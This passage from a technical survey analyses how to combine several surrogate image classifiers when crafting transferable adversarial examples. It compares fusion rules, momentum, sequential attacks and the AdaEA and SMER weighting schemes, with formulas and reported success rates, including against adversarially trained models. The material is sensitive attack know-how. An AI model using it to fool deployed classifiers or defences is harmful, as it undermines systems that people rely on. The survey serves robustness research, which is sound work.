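### How much the choice matters

Averaging over the four left-out networks shows how the fusion rule compares in importance with the underlying attack:

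| Underlying attack | Logit fusion | Probability fusion | Loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 40.1% | 37.4% | 36.9% |
| I-FGSM | 57.8% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 78.8% | 75.4% | 72.6% |

Adding momentum to logit fusion raises the success rate by 21 points, more than three times the gap between the best and worst fusion rules under MI-FGSM. Loss fusion with momentum beats logit fusion without it on every held-out network, by 10 to 22 points.

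Momentum helped about as much in a more recent experiment by Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. They averaged the logits of three Inception-type networks and used a budget of 8/255, half the usual. Adding momentum raised the success rate on an unseen ResNet-101 from 12.3% (I-FGSM) to 32.2% (MI-FGSM), and the rates on two adversarially trained victims by 18 and 22 points. The best attack they tested, which also averaged logits, reached 63.2% on the ResNet-101, 31 points higher than MI-FGSM.

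A tester with limited time should therefore choose the underlying attack first. Choosing among the three averages is still worthwhile because they all require the same computation, one gradient calculation per surrogate at every step.

### Does the gradient analysis predict the ranking?

The FGSM results are a good test of the gradient formulas, because FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which every surrogate still classifies correctly. There, loss fusion and probability fusion both concentrate on the least confident surrogates and should behave almost alike, while logit fusion weights all surrogates evenly. The measured rates fit this prediction, with probability and loss fusion half a point apart and logit fusion about three points ahead of both.

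Probability fusion fools unseen models more often than loss fusion, by 0.9 points under I-FGSM and 2.8 points under MI-FGSM. This is expected, because once an attack has fooled some surrogates, probability fusion moves weight towards those that still classify the image correctly.

Loss fusion should also leave more surrogates unfooled after ten steps, since it keeps working on those it has already fooled. Under I-FGSM, its success rate on the surrogates was between 93.8% and 98.2%, while logit fusion's never fell below 99.5%. In the three tests where loss fusion was clearly worse on the surrogates, by 3 to 6 points, logit fusion led by 8.5 to 10.8 points on the unseen network. When ResNet-152 was the unseen network and the surrogates all came from the Inception family, loss fusion was only 1.4 points worse on the surrogates, and logit fusion's lead on the unseen network was only 3.4 points.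 The three formulas coincide when the surrogates' probabilities agree, so the choice of rule should matter less when the surrogates are similar. This evidence is only suggestive, because the unseen network also changed between tests.

Fooling more surrogates can't fully explain better transfer. In the same ResNet-152 test, probability fusion fooled the surrogates slightly more often than logit fusion did, yet its transfer success rate was 2.5 points lower under I-FGSM and 2.6 points lower under MI-FGSM. These gaps may be partly noise. If they are real, the reason may be that logit fusion keeps changing the image until the surrogates favour a common wrong label, as in the fox and wolf example. Testing this would require counting how often the surrogates agree on the same wrong label, which success rates don't show.

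There is also some evidence against the idea that loss fusion wastes effort on surrogates it has already fooled. *Strength in Numbers* attacked a group of four networks and tried capping each network's loss, so that the attack would gain nothing from making a fooled network more wrong. The cap should have helped if wasted effort were the main problem, but it weakened the attack. However, the victim was the same four networks acting as a group, and making one member very wrong can help to tip the group's average. That benefit doesn't apply to an unseen victim, so the result may not carry over.

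Running all three rules for 50 steps would help to show why logit fusion leads. Its lead should shrink if it mainly reaches the same kind of image in fewer steps, and last if it finds a different kind. The comparison by Dong and colleagues and the later one by Zhang and colleagues both stop at ten steps.

### A second comparison, with transformers among the victims

Zhang and colleagues used four surrogates (ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet) and four victims. The victims were two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNeXt-50, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. The attack was again ten iterations of MI-FGSM with a budget of 16/255.

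Logit fusion succeeded 82.3% of the time, while the other two averages reached 72.4% and 73.5%. The researchers rank probability fusion above loss fusion, but a 1.1-point gap on one set of surrogates is weak evidence for ranking either above the other.

Logit fusion's lead of nine or ten points is larger than in the older experiment. This may be because these surrogates range from a small MobileNet to a ResNet-101 and so probably differ more in confidence. Large differences in confidence make loss and probability fusion neglect some surrogates. Nobody has checked this explanation by measuring the surrogates' confidence and comparing it with the lead.

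The published table gives a single success rate for all four victims, so most of the lead could come from the two convolutional ones. The test set has ten images from each ImageNet class, and its description doesn't mention removing images that a victim already gets wrong. If those images stayed in, they counted as successes under every rule, which would raise all the rates and narrow the gaps between them. The ranking would stay the same, but the rates would not be comparable with those from experiments that remove such images.

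The same table includes results for asynchronous input transformation. Many attacks randomly shift, resize or rotate the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. They usually give every surrogate the same altered copy, but the asynchronous version gives each surrogate a different one. This raised logit fusion from 82.3% to 86.5% but added only 0.7 and 1.5 points to the other two kinds of averaging, which widened logit fusion's lead to more than 11 points.

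### Attacking one surrogate at a time

The sequential attack, in which the surrogates take turns, did better than any plain average in this experiment, with a success rate of 85.2%. If $k(t)$ is the surrogate whose turn it is and $J_{k(t)}$ is its loss, the momentum update becomes:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J_{k(t)}(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J_{k(t)}(x_t,y)\rVert_1}$$

Each gradient in the running sum comes from a slightly different image, because the attack has moved between turns.

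Zhang and colleagues suspected that a fixed order might tie the image too closely to particular surrogates, so they also tried reshuffling the order at random during the attack. Success rose to 87.8%. (Their text puts the gain at 1.6 points, but the table shows 2.6.)

The order of the surrogates could matter because of momentum. When $\mu$ is 1, a gradient contributes to the step where it is computed and to every later step. With four surrogates in a fixed order and ten updates, the first surrogate's gradients contribute 18 times in total and the fourth's only 10. With 40 updates the relative imbalance is much smaller, 220 against 190. Shuffling the order evens out the contributions on average.

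Shuffling helped much less against defended models. The researchers combined all their tricks against five defences, then removed them one after another. Removing the shuffling lowered success by about half a point on average.

#### Why does it win?

Zhang and colleagues argue that improving one objective at a time is a greedy strategy, which works well when there are only a few iterations. They also compare saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence a classifier. On a photograph of a bird, the sequential attack's map covers a larger area than logit fusion's. A single photograph illustrates their hypothesis but provides little evidence for it.

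A simpler explanation is that the sequential attack may update the image more often. The researchers set the number of iterations at ten and say their approach uses all the surrogates in every iteration. If this applies to the sequential attack, it makes 40 updates with four surrogates, while logit fusion makes ten. Both need 40 gradient calculations, and so the same amount of computation, but the sequential attack adjusts the image after every gradient calculation instead of every four.

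The extra updates could also loosen a constraint on the usual attack, whose ten steps of 1.6/255 take a pixel to the edge of the budget only if it moves in the same direction every time. With 40 steps of the same size, a pixel can reverse several times and still use the full budget. Zhang and colleagues found that larger steps helped several momentum attacks in their single-surrogate tests, so this difference alone might account for a lead of 2.9 points.

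If each iteration uses one surrogate instead, the sequential attack needs a quarter of the gradient calculations, which makes its win more impressive. Running logit fusion for 40 updates of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from the number of updates.

Normalisation could matter as well. In standard MI-FGSM, the sequential attack rescales each surrogate's gradient separately before adding it to the sum, so a surrogate that gives the true class 0.999 contributes as much as one that gives it 0.90. Loss fusion rescales only after merging, by which point the more confident surrogate's contribution is about a hundredth of the other's. Attacking the surrogates in turn removes that imbalance, and this benefit doesn't depend on the attack being greedy. This could explain why the sequential attack beats loss fusion by more than 11 points but beats logit fusion, which has no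 such imbalance, by only 2.9. The explanation requires the experiment to have used the standard normalisation, which the momentum algorithms printed in the paper omit.

Other experiments give the greedy account only limited support. In *Strength in Numbers*, attacking the average loss of the four networks worked slightly better than attacking one network chosen at random at each step, provided the attack ran for enough iterations. This is consistent with the claim by Zhang and colleagues, which is about attacks with few iterations, but it suggests that the advantage disappears with more iterations. The result is also about fooling known networks, and transfer to unseen ones could differ.

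A transfer experiment by Zhang and colleagues also favours using more of the surrogates at once. They added their tricks to the stochastic serial attack, which uses a random subset of the surrogates in each iteration. Their own approach, which uses every surrogate, did better by an average of 1.6 points over seven victims.

The sequential attack's lead over logit fusion is also small. Using a different transformation for each surrogate raised logit fusion to 86.5%, above the plain sequential attack but 1.3 points below the shuffled one.

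### Where the ranking is untested

Logit fusion is still common, but its popularity adds little to the evidence. Tao and colleagues attack only averaged logits, citing Dong and colleagues' result as their reason, and do not retest the ranking.

Dong and colleagues used only logit fusion against adversarially trained models. With six surrogates and 20 steps of MI-FGSM, they fooled three such models between 23% and 40% of the time. The attack can therefore work on defended models, but these results don't show whether another kind of averaging would have done better.

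Zhang and colleagues use transformers only as victims in their comparison. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), a paper on attacks with several transformer surrogates, notes that such groups have received less attention. It describes a way of altering the surrogates themselves, for instance by dropping some of the parts that relate one image patch to another, which is a separate question from where to merge their outputs. The formulas apply to any network with logits, so they predict the same unequal pulls for transformers. The effect on transfer depends on how much the transformers' confidence and logit scales differ.

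#### Targeted attacks

The largest gap in the evidence concerns targeted attacks, because the algebra gives a reason to expect a different ranking there. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) uses logit fusion based on experiments by Dong and colleagues, but their comparison of the three rules covers only untargeted attacks.

The formulas suggest that probability fusion should do worst in a short targeted attack. They don't clearly show whether logit fusion or loss fusion is better, since the two start out almost alike, but loss fusion should benefit from focusing later on the surrogates the attack hasn't yet fooled.

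The choice of loss function may well matter more. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) makes each targeted adversarial image on three of four dissimilar networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3), weighted equally, and tests it on the fourth. Images made with ordinary cross-entropy transferred poorly. Dividing the logits by 5 before softmax improved transfer substantially and also beat the Logit loss, an earlier alternative that simply raises the target's logit.

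With the Logit loss, averaging the surrogates' logits gives the same loss and the same gradient as averaging their losses, because the loss is the target class's logit with a minus sign.

Dividing the logits has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose two equally weighted surrogates in a two-class problem give the target probabilities of 0.999 and 0.90. Under loss fusion with ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is 100 times as large for the second surrogate as for the first. Dividing the logits by 5 lowers the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.61, and the ratio falls to about 2. As the divisor grows, every surrogate's probabilities become nearly uniform, and the three fusion rules converge on the same gradient direction. The ranking measured with ordinary cross-entropy may therefore matter much less for targeted attacks that already rescale their logits.

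## Should every surrogate count equally?

The comparisons so far gave every surrogate the same weight, $1/K$. Even with equal weights, some surrogates influence the attack more than others, because of the fusion rule and the size of each network's logits. Several researchers therefore choose the weights deliberately, either setting them once by hand or updating them at every step of the attack.

### Weights set by hand

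Dong and colleagues used equal weights in their hold-out tests, but unequal weights in the entries that won both attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. The organisers capped the change to each pixel at between 4 and 16 levels and ran every entrant's images through every submitted defence.

The winning untargeted entry used a weighted average of the logits of eight networks. Seven each had a weight of 1/7.25, or 13.8%, and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had 0.25/7.25, or 3.4%. Dong and colleagues don't explain the lower weight. Four of the eight networks were versions of Inception v3, so it may have been a correction for redundancy. It cut their combined share from 50%, under equal weights, to 45%.

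The targeted entry weighted its surrogates even less equally. For budgets below 8 it used only two, an ordinary Inception v3 with a weight of 1/3 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 with a weight of 2/3. For larger budgets it used five, again with unequal weights. The victim models would be defended, so it was reasonable to favour a defended surrogate.

Winning the contests is only weak evidence that these weights work better than equal ones. The entries also used momentum, which few attacks did at the time, and Dong and colleagues don't report results for the same entries with equal weights.

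### Weighting the surrogate that resists most

Giving more weight to the harder surrogate can be made automatic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, treat the choice of weights as a contest. The attacker picks a perturbation $\delta$ to make the weighted loss small, while an imaginary opponent picks the weights to make it large:

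$$\min_{\delta} \; \max_{w} \; \sum_k w_k F_k(x+\delta) \; - \; \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_k \Big(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

Here $F_k$ is a margin loss equal to the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, with a floor. It falls as the image gets better at fooling surrogate $k$, so the opponent puts weight on the surrogates that still classify the image correctly. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

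Without the second term, the opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the surrogate with the highest loss. The attack would then work on one surrogate until another became the worst, and jump between them. The second term penalises departures from $1/K$. For a fixed image, as long as no weight reaches zero, the opponent's best choice is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{F_k - \bar F}{\gamma}$$

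where $\bar F$ is the average loss. With four surrogates and $\gamma = 3$, a surrogate whose loss is 0.6 above the average gets a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.25. A very large $\gamma$ brings back equal weights, and a $\gamma$ near zero brings back the pure worst case.

The attack doesn't solve for these weights exactly. It alternates one step on the image with one step on the weights:

$$\delta_t = \text{proj}\Big(\delta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_k w_{k,t-1} \nabla_\delta F_k\Big)$$

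$$w_t = \text{proj}\Big(w_{t-1} + \lambda \big[F - \gamma (w_{t-1} - 1/K)\big]\Big)$$

The first projection brings the image back within the perturbation budget. The second subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the final weights add up to one.

Suppose the four weights start at 0.25, $\lambda$ is 1/50, and the margin losses are −10, −10, 5 and 0. The image has fooled the first two surrogates by a wide margin, has not yet fooled the third, and is on the decision boundary of the fourth. The penalty is zero at equal weights, so the step changes the weights to 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.25. These add up to 0.70, so we add 0.075 to each to bring the total to 1, which gives 0.125, 0.125, 0.425 and 0.325. After one step, the third surrogate has more than three times the weight of the first.

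Unlike probability fusion, this method keeps pushing the adversarial example toward fooling a very confident surrogate that it has not yet fooled. Choosing the weights also adds little computation, because the attack has to compute each surrogate's loss anyway. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack took 1.31 times as long as the version with equal weights.

#### Results on the surrogates themselves

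The experiments used small images and small networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the researchers attacked four models with a budget of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Model A was fully connected, and B, C and D were convolutional. They counted an image as a success only if it fooled all four models. They ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 0.05.

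| Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Set by hand from the models' known robustness | 74.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal, with each model's loss capped | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| Adaptive weights, averaged and then frozen | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Adaptive | 90.2% | 84.4% |

With equal weights on MNIST, the attack fooled A and B almost every time, but C still classified 41% of the images correctly and D 35%. Adaptive weights cut those figures to 7% and 6%, while the attack's success rate on A and B fell by less than two percentage points. The weight on D rose to 0.45 early in the attack, then fell to about 0.3 once the attack had made progress on D.

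Frozen weights account for about 70% of the gain on both datasets. They are averages of the adaptive attack's weights (0.08, 0.08, 0.54 and 0.30 on MNIST), so they reflect which models are generally hard to fool. The other 30% comes from adjusting the weights to the individual image and to progress during the attack.

Using only the hard models, C and D, as surrogates on MNIST lowered the success rate on all four models to 29.3%, because A's accuracy rose back to 60%. An easily fooled model therefore still needs some weight for the attack to keep fooling it.

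Capping the losses weakened the attack in *Strength in Numbers*, but the victim there was the group's average. Here each model has to be wrong on its own, so pushing a model further once it is wrong gains nothing.

An earlier version of the work, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), reports the largest gains on CIFAR-10 at moderate budgets, between 0.03 and 0.05. A larger budget leaves more room to fool every model, whatever the weights are. Transfer tests customarily use a budget of 16/255, or 0.063, but on larger images and harder tasks.

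#### Would the same weights help against an unseen victim?

All these figures are for models whose weights the attacker has. They show that worst-case weighting is a good way to fool a known group of models, but that matters for transfer only if the resistant surrogates resemble the victim.

The CIFAR-10 result gives some reason for doubt. Nearly all of the gain came from model A, whose accuracy on the adversarial images fell from 19.7% to 7.2%, while the other three changed by about a point or less. Model A is the fully connected network, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy on clean images is 55%, the lowest of the four. It was the hardest to fool together with the others, probably because it works so differently from a convolutional network. An attacker expecting a modern victim model would have little reason to use the budget on it.

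A resistant surrogate can be informative when its resistance comes from something the victim shares, such as adversarial training. But a surrogate may also resist because of a quirk the victim lacks, and the two cases can't be told apart from the loss alone.

### Weighting the surrogate whose gradient transfers best

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, score each surrogate by how well its gradient works on the other surrogates. Their method, AdaEA, thus runs what amounts to a small hold-out test at every step, so its score comes closer to measuring whether the attack will transfer to an unseen model.

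First, AdaEA computes each surrogate's gradient $g_i$ at the current image. It then makes one trial image per surrogate by taking a single step along the sign of that gradient, and runs every trial image through every surrogate. Write $s_{k,i}$ for surrogate $k$'s cross-entropy loss on the trial image made with surrogate $i$:

$$s_{k,i} = J_k\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_i),\, y\big)$$

The score of surrogate $i$ compares the loss its step causes in each of the others with the loss that each of those causes in itself:

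$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

A surrogate's own gradient is normally the best guide to raising its loss in one step, so the ratios mostly lie between 0 and 1. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and AdaEA uses the weights to average the logits:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how sharply the weights respond to differences in the average ratios. Suppose four surrogates have average ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29. With $\beta = 10$, the value Chen and colleagues use, they are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, so modest differences in ratio produce large differences in weight.

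With four surrogates, the scoring adds, at each step, 16 forward passes for the trial images and another gradient calculation through the fused logits once the weights are known.

The ratio compares the losses after the trial step, not how much the step raised them. Once the image has fooled the surrogates and their losses are large, one more step changes them proportionally little, so all the ratios approach 1 and the weights become more equal. The weighting should therefore have most of its effect in the early steps.

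The other consequence is that related surrogates raise each other's scores. With three near-identical ResNets and one transformer, a step made on a ResNet might have a ratio of 1 on the other ResNets and 0.4 on the transformer, while the transformer's step might have a ratio of 0.4 on each ResNet. The average ratios would then be 0.8 for each ResNet and 0.4 for the transformer. With $\beta = 10$, the transformer would get a weight of only 0.6%, even though it is the only surrogate that differs much from the others.

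In practice, transfer is less symmetrical than that. Chen and colleagues found that images made on transformers fooled convolutional victims more readily than the reverse, and this asymmetry raises a transformer's score. With three convolutional surrogates and one transformer, AdaEA still raised average success on transformer victims from 22.5% to 30.6%. Either the similarity among the convolutional surrogates didn't cancel the benefit, or other parts of the method made up for it.

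### Filtering out pixels on which surrogates disagree

AdaEA has a second part, separate from the weights, that compares the surrogates' gradients at each pixel. A surrogate's gradient at a pixel is a vector with three entries, one per colour channel. AdaEA takes the cosine of the angle between each pair of surrogates' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It averages the cosines over all pairs and sets the fused gradient to zero at any pixel where the average is at or below a threshold $\eta$. With I-FGSM, which AdaEA uses by default, such a pixel doesn't change in that step.

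Chen and colleagues set $\eta$ to −0.3. What this means depends on the number of surrogates. If $u_k$ is surrogate $k$'s arrow rescaled to length 1, then

$$\Big\lVert \sum_k u_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,\bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the average cosine. The left-hand side can't be negative, so $\bar d$ can't be below $-1/(K-1)$. With four surrogates that limit is −0.33, barely past the threshold. The filter then removes only pixels at which the four arrows nearly cancel, for example when two surrogates pull one way and two pull the other. A split of three against one has an average cosine of zero and passes.

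With two surrogates, the same threshold of −0.3 is much stricter, because it removes every pixel where the two arrows are more than about 107 degrees apart. With five or more, it would remove nothing, because the average can't go below −0.25. This assumes an average over all the surrogates, as the text accompanying the filter's formula describes. The printed formula instead uses one surrogate's average cosine with the others, which can go lower. Anyone using AdaEA with a different number of surrogates should therefore reset the threshold.

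#### How much AdaEA gains

The main tests used four surrogates, two convolutional (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small transformers, against eight victims, four of them transformers. The attack ran I-FGSM for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has tiny photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Equal weights | AdaEA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 45.1% | 18.5 points |
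| CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | 71.1% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet | 46.4% | 49.4% | 3.0 points |

The gain on ImageNet, the dataset that most transfer research relies on, is a sixth of the gain on CIFAR-10. It is also uneven across victims. Averaging the published rates over each family gives a rise of 5.0 points on the transformers but only 1.0 point on the convolutional networks.

AdaEA improves less on equal weights when the underlying attack is stronger. On CIFAR-10, it added 24 points to one-step FGSM and about 18 to both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. It added 8 points to an attack that randomly resizes the image before each gradient calculation, which had already reached 72.4% with equal weights.

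#### Weights or filter?

Chen and colleagues also ran the two parts separately on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no filter | 30.0% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptive weights only | 39.5% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Filter only | 38.3% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Both | 40.9% | 49.7% | 44.8% |

AdaEA's adaptive weights alone add 12.5 points to the success rate, and its filter alone adds 15.1. Together they add 17.5, far less than the sum of the two, so their effects must largely overlap. (The results table lists the joint gain as 22.4, which doesn't match the success rates in the same table.) Once the filter is in place, the weights add only 2.4 points, so describing AdaEA as a weighting method overstates their contribution.

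Unequal weights and the filter overlap because both deal with pixels on which the surrogates disagree. When the gradients from two transformers and two convolutional networks push a pixel in opposite directions, their equally weighted average is small and its sign is nearly arbitrary. Unequal weights favour one side and the filter leaves the pixel unchanged, either of which is better than a step in an arbitrary direction.

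The ablation doesn't show how the 3.0 points on ImageNet divide between the two parts. If the proportions were the same there, using adaptive weights as well as the filter would add less than half a point.

#### Sensitivity to the two settings

Chen and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$ and $\eta$ with two surrogates, a ResNet-18 and a small transformer. A larger $\beta$ raised success against transformer victims and lowered it against convolutional ones, which suggests that the scores favoured the transformer surrogate. A larger $\eta$, which filters out more pixels, also raised success greatly against transformers but lowered it slightly against convolutional networks. No single value of $\beta$ or $\eta$ was best for both kinds of victim.

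The AdaEA paper sets $\beta = 10$ and $\eta = -0.3$ because average success on the target models peaked at those values. An attacker who can't query the target couldn't choose them this way. Equal weighting has no such settings to tune, so part of AdaEA's lead may come from fitting them to the target models. Tuning on a held-out surrogate would have kept the comparison fair. The paper also uses the same threshold $\eta$ for four surrogates as for two, although it filters out a different set of pixels with four.

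### One surrogate at a time, with learned weights

*Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SMER, which combines adaptive weights with a sequential attack. Tang and colleagues argue that reducing the differences between surrogates, as AdaEA does, has a drawback, and that the attack should let each surrogate act alone.

Each of SMER's ten outer steps contains an inner loop that goes through the surrogates four times in random order. With four surrogates, that makes 16 inner steps. At each one, SMER multiplies the next surrogate's logits by that surrogate's weight, computes the cross-entropy gradient, normalises it and adds it to an inner running sum. It then moves a temporary copy of the image along the sign of that sum. When the loop ends, SMER discards the temporary copy and uses the inner sum in the ordinary MI-FGSM update of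 the real image.

SMER also updates the weights at every inner step. It averages all the surrogates' logits with the current weights and calls the resulting loss the reward $R$:

$$R = J\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k,\; y\Big)$$

It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, with a learning rate of 0.02, to reduce $-\ln R$ and so increase $R$. Tang and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, but here the reward is a known function of the weights.

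#### What the reward favours

Differentiating the reward shows which surrogates gain weight. With $q$ for the softmax of the weighted logits,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_k} = \sum_c q_c\, z_{k,c} - z_{k,y}$$

The derivative is positive when the average of surrogate $k$'s logits, weighted by the fused probabilities, exceeds its logit for the true class. This happens for surrogates that the image has already fooled. In the earlier two-class example, surrogate A gave the true class a probability of 0.01 and surrogate B gave it 0.90. Starting from equal weights of 0.5, the derivative is 3.5 for A and −1.7 for B, so SMER raises the weight on A and lowers it on B.

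Wang, Zhang and colleagues use worst-case weighting, which chooses the weights that make the attack look least successful. Tang and colleagues do the opposite and choose the weights that make it look most successful, so the reward can rise without any change to the image when weight moves to a surrogate that already misclassifies it.

The weights also affect the image less than one might expect. SMER normalises each surrogate's gradient before adding it to the sum, which cancels the weight's effect on the gradient's size. Every surrogate has the same number of turns, and each turn contributes a gradient of the same total size, so in this sense SMER treats its surrogates almost equally. The weight can change only the gradient's direction, by making that surrogate's probabilities sharper or flatter, much as dividing the logits by 5 does in *Logit Margin Matters*. If there are only two classes,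 even the direction stays the same.

#### Results and ablation

Tang and colleagues tested SMER on ImageNet-type images with the usual budget of 16/255. With MI-FGSM and the same four surrogates as in the main AdaEA tests, average success was:

| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| AdaEA | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| SMER | 90.8% | 88.4% |

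AdaEA's gain is again small on the convolutional networks and larger on the transformers. In another test, with only convolutional surrogates and three adversarially trained victims, AdaEA reached 37.0%, equal weights 44.0% and SMER 62.1%. Adaptive weighting can therefore lower transfer compared with equal weights, at least when its settings come from a different set of surrogates and victims.

The difference was largest in a targeted test against the same three defended victims, where the underlying attack also transformed the image before each gradient calculation. Equal weights succeeded on 2.3% of images, AdaEA on 2.6% and SMER on 27.3%. Targeted attacks usually need more steps than untargeted ones (Dong and colleagues used 20 or 40 in the competition), so SMER's inner loops probably help here regardless of the weights.

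Those loops make the comparison uneven. Ten outer steps with 16 inner steps each need 160 gradient calculations, compared with 40 for ten steps of plain logit fusion on four surrogates. SMER also runs the temporary image through all four surrogates at every inner step to compute the reward.

The ablation starts from ordinary logit fusion, adds the learned weights, and then adds the one-at-a-time inner loop. Success against the adversarially trained victims rises at each stage. This shows that learned weights help when the attack fuses the logits, where they determine each surrogate's share. But the ablation doesn't test the inner loop with fixed weights, so it can't show that learned weights still help in the finished method, where normalisation removes most of their effect.

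Other results suggest that the inner loop could account for much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues' shuffled sequential attack has no learned weights, and it beat logit fusion by 5.5 points. Within SMER, random order was about 5 points better than a fixed order. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found SMER competitive against victims unlike its surrogates, but that result is for the whole method and can't show which part is responsible.

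### What can a weight learn without the victim?

Each of these methods measures something about the surrogates and uses it as a guide to an unseen model. Worst-case weighting measures which surrogates resist the attack, AdaEA measures which surrogates' gradients transfer to the others, and SMER measures which surrogates the attack has already fooled. Worst-case weighting and SMER's reward assign opposite weights, yet both improved results in their developers' tests, one on known models and the other on unseen ones. Because the tests differ, the results don't contradict each other, but they make it unlikely that either rule has found the one correct set of weights.

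The framework of Yao and colleagues, in which the surrogates' average loss estimates the average over all possible classifiers, gives a clearer idea of when weights should be equal. If the surrogates are independent draws, the variance of the weighted estimate is proportional to $\sum_k w_k^2$, which is smallest when every weight is $1/K$. Unequal weights have the same effect on the variance as using fewer surrogates, and the equivalent number is

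$$K_{eff} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

The competition entry's unequal weights reduced its eight surrogates to an effective number of 7.4, which is almost no loss. The frozen worst-case weights on MNIST reduce four models to 2.5. In the AdaEA example with $\beta = 10$, the weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64 reduce four surrogates to 2.1. An adaptive method has to gain enough information about the victim to make up for the smaller effective number.

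Equal weights may not give the lowest variance when some surrogates are related. Suppose an ensemble has three ResNets and a transformer, whose losses all have the same variance. The ResNets' losses have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and none with the transformer's. Averaging the three ResNets is hardly more informative than using one of them, and the variance of the weighted average loss is lowest with a weight of 48% on the transformer and 17% on each ResNet. An attacker could choose such weights without knowing anything about the victim, by measuring how the surrogates' losses vary together. AdaEA tends to give related surrogates more weight instead, because adversarial examples made on one of them tend to fool the others, which raises its score.

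Knowledge of the likely victims can also justify unequal weights. The winning competition entrants knew they would face defences, which they could not have learned from their surrogates' losses. If half the likely victims are transformers but only a quarter of the surrogates are, giving the transformer surrogates half the weight makes the average represent the victims better, but it reduces the effective number of surrogates.

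Weighting can only recombine the surrogates an attacker already has. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* describes both AdaEA and SMER as optimising the combination of fixed models. AdaEA's own tests on CIFAR-10 indicate how much the choice of surrogates can matter compared with their weights. With ResNet-18, Inception v3 and one small transformer as surrogates, AdaEA fooled convolutional victims 31.0% of the time and transformers 18.6%. Plain averaging over three small transformers fooled convolutional victims 36.7% of the time and transformers 69.8%. The 69.8% is inflated because one of the surrogates was closely related to a victim, but this doesn't explain the 36.7%, since those victims were convolutional and none of the surrogates was.

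## What happens when the surrogates' gradients conflict?

Changing the weights changes how much each surrogate's gradient counts, but not where it points. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, any small step that raises one surrogate's loss lowers the other's, whatever the weights. Researchers usually measure agreement between gradients by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2 \, \lVert g_j \rVert_2}$$

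AdaEA's filter applies this measure pixel by pixel, but it can also compare whole gradients. Perpendicular gradients have a cosine of 0, and two gradients conflict when their cosine is negative, because a small step along either gradient then lowers the other surrogate's loss. (This section assumes an untargeted attack unless it says otherwise, so a helpful step is one that raises the loss.)

### How similar are the gradients?

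In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, which introduced SVRE, Xiong, Lin and colleagues compared the gradients of several ImageNet networks on the same image. They kept only the sign of each gradient entry and found that the cosine similarities between networks were extremely low. They argue that an attack that averages the surrogates' outputs and ignores these differences overfits to the surrogates.

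If two gradients have the same sign on a share $a$ of the pixel values, the cosine between their sign vectors is $2a - 1$. A cosine of 0.1 therefore means that the two networks agree on the sign of 55% of the values.

One image is a small sample, but Liu and colleagues had found a similar result in 2016 using the full gradients. For most images, the cosines between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were all close to zero.

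Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, found much more agreement. For a ResNet-18, a VGG-16, a GoogLeNet and an EfficientNet on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between each pair's gradients was between 0.34 and 0.44. Their networks were adversarially trained and their images had only 3,072 values each, either of which might explain the difference from ImageNet. The researchers did not find in either setting that gradients typically oppose each other.

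### Why perpendicular gradients are not opposed

Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.0026, so even a cosine of 0.05 is about 19 standard deviations above zero.

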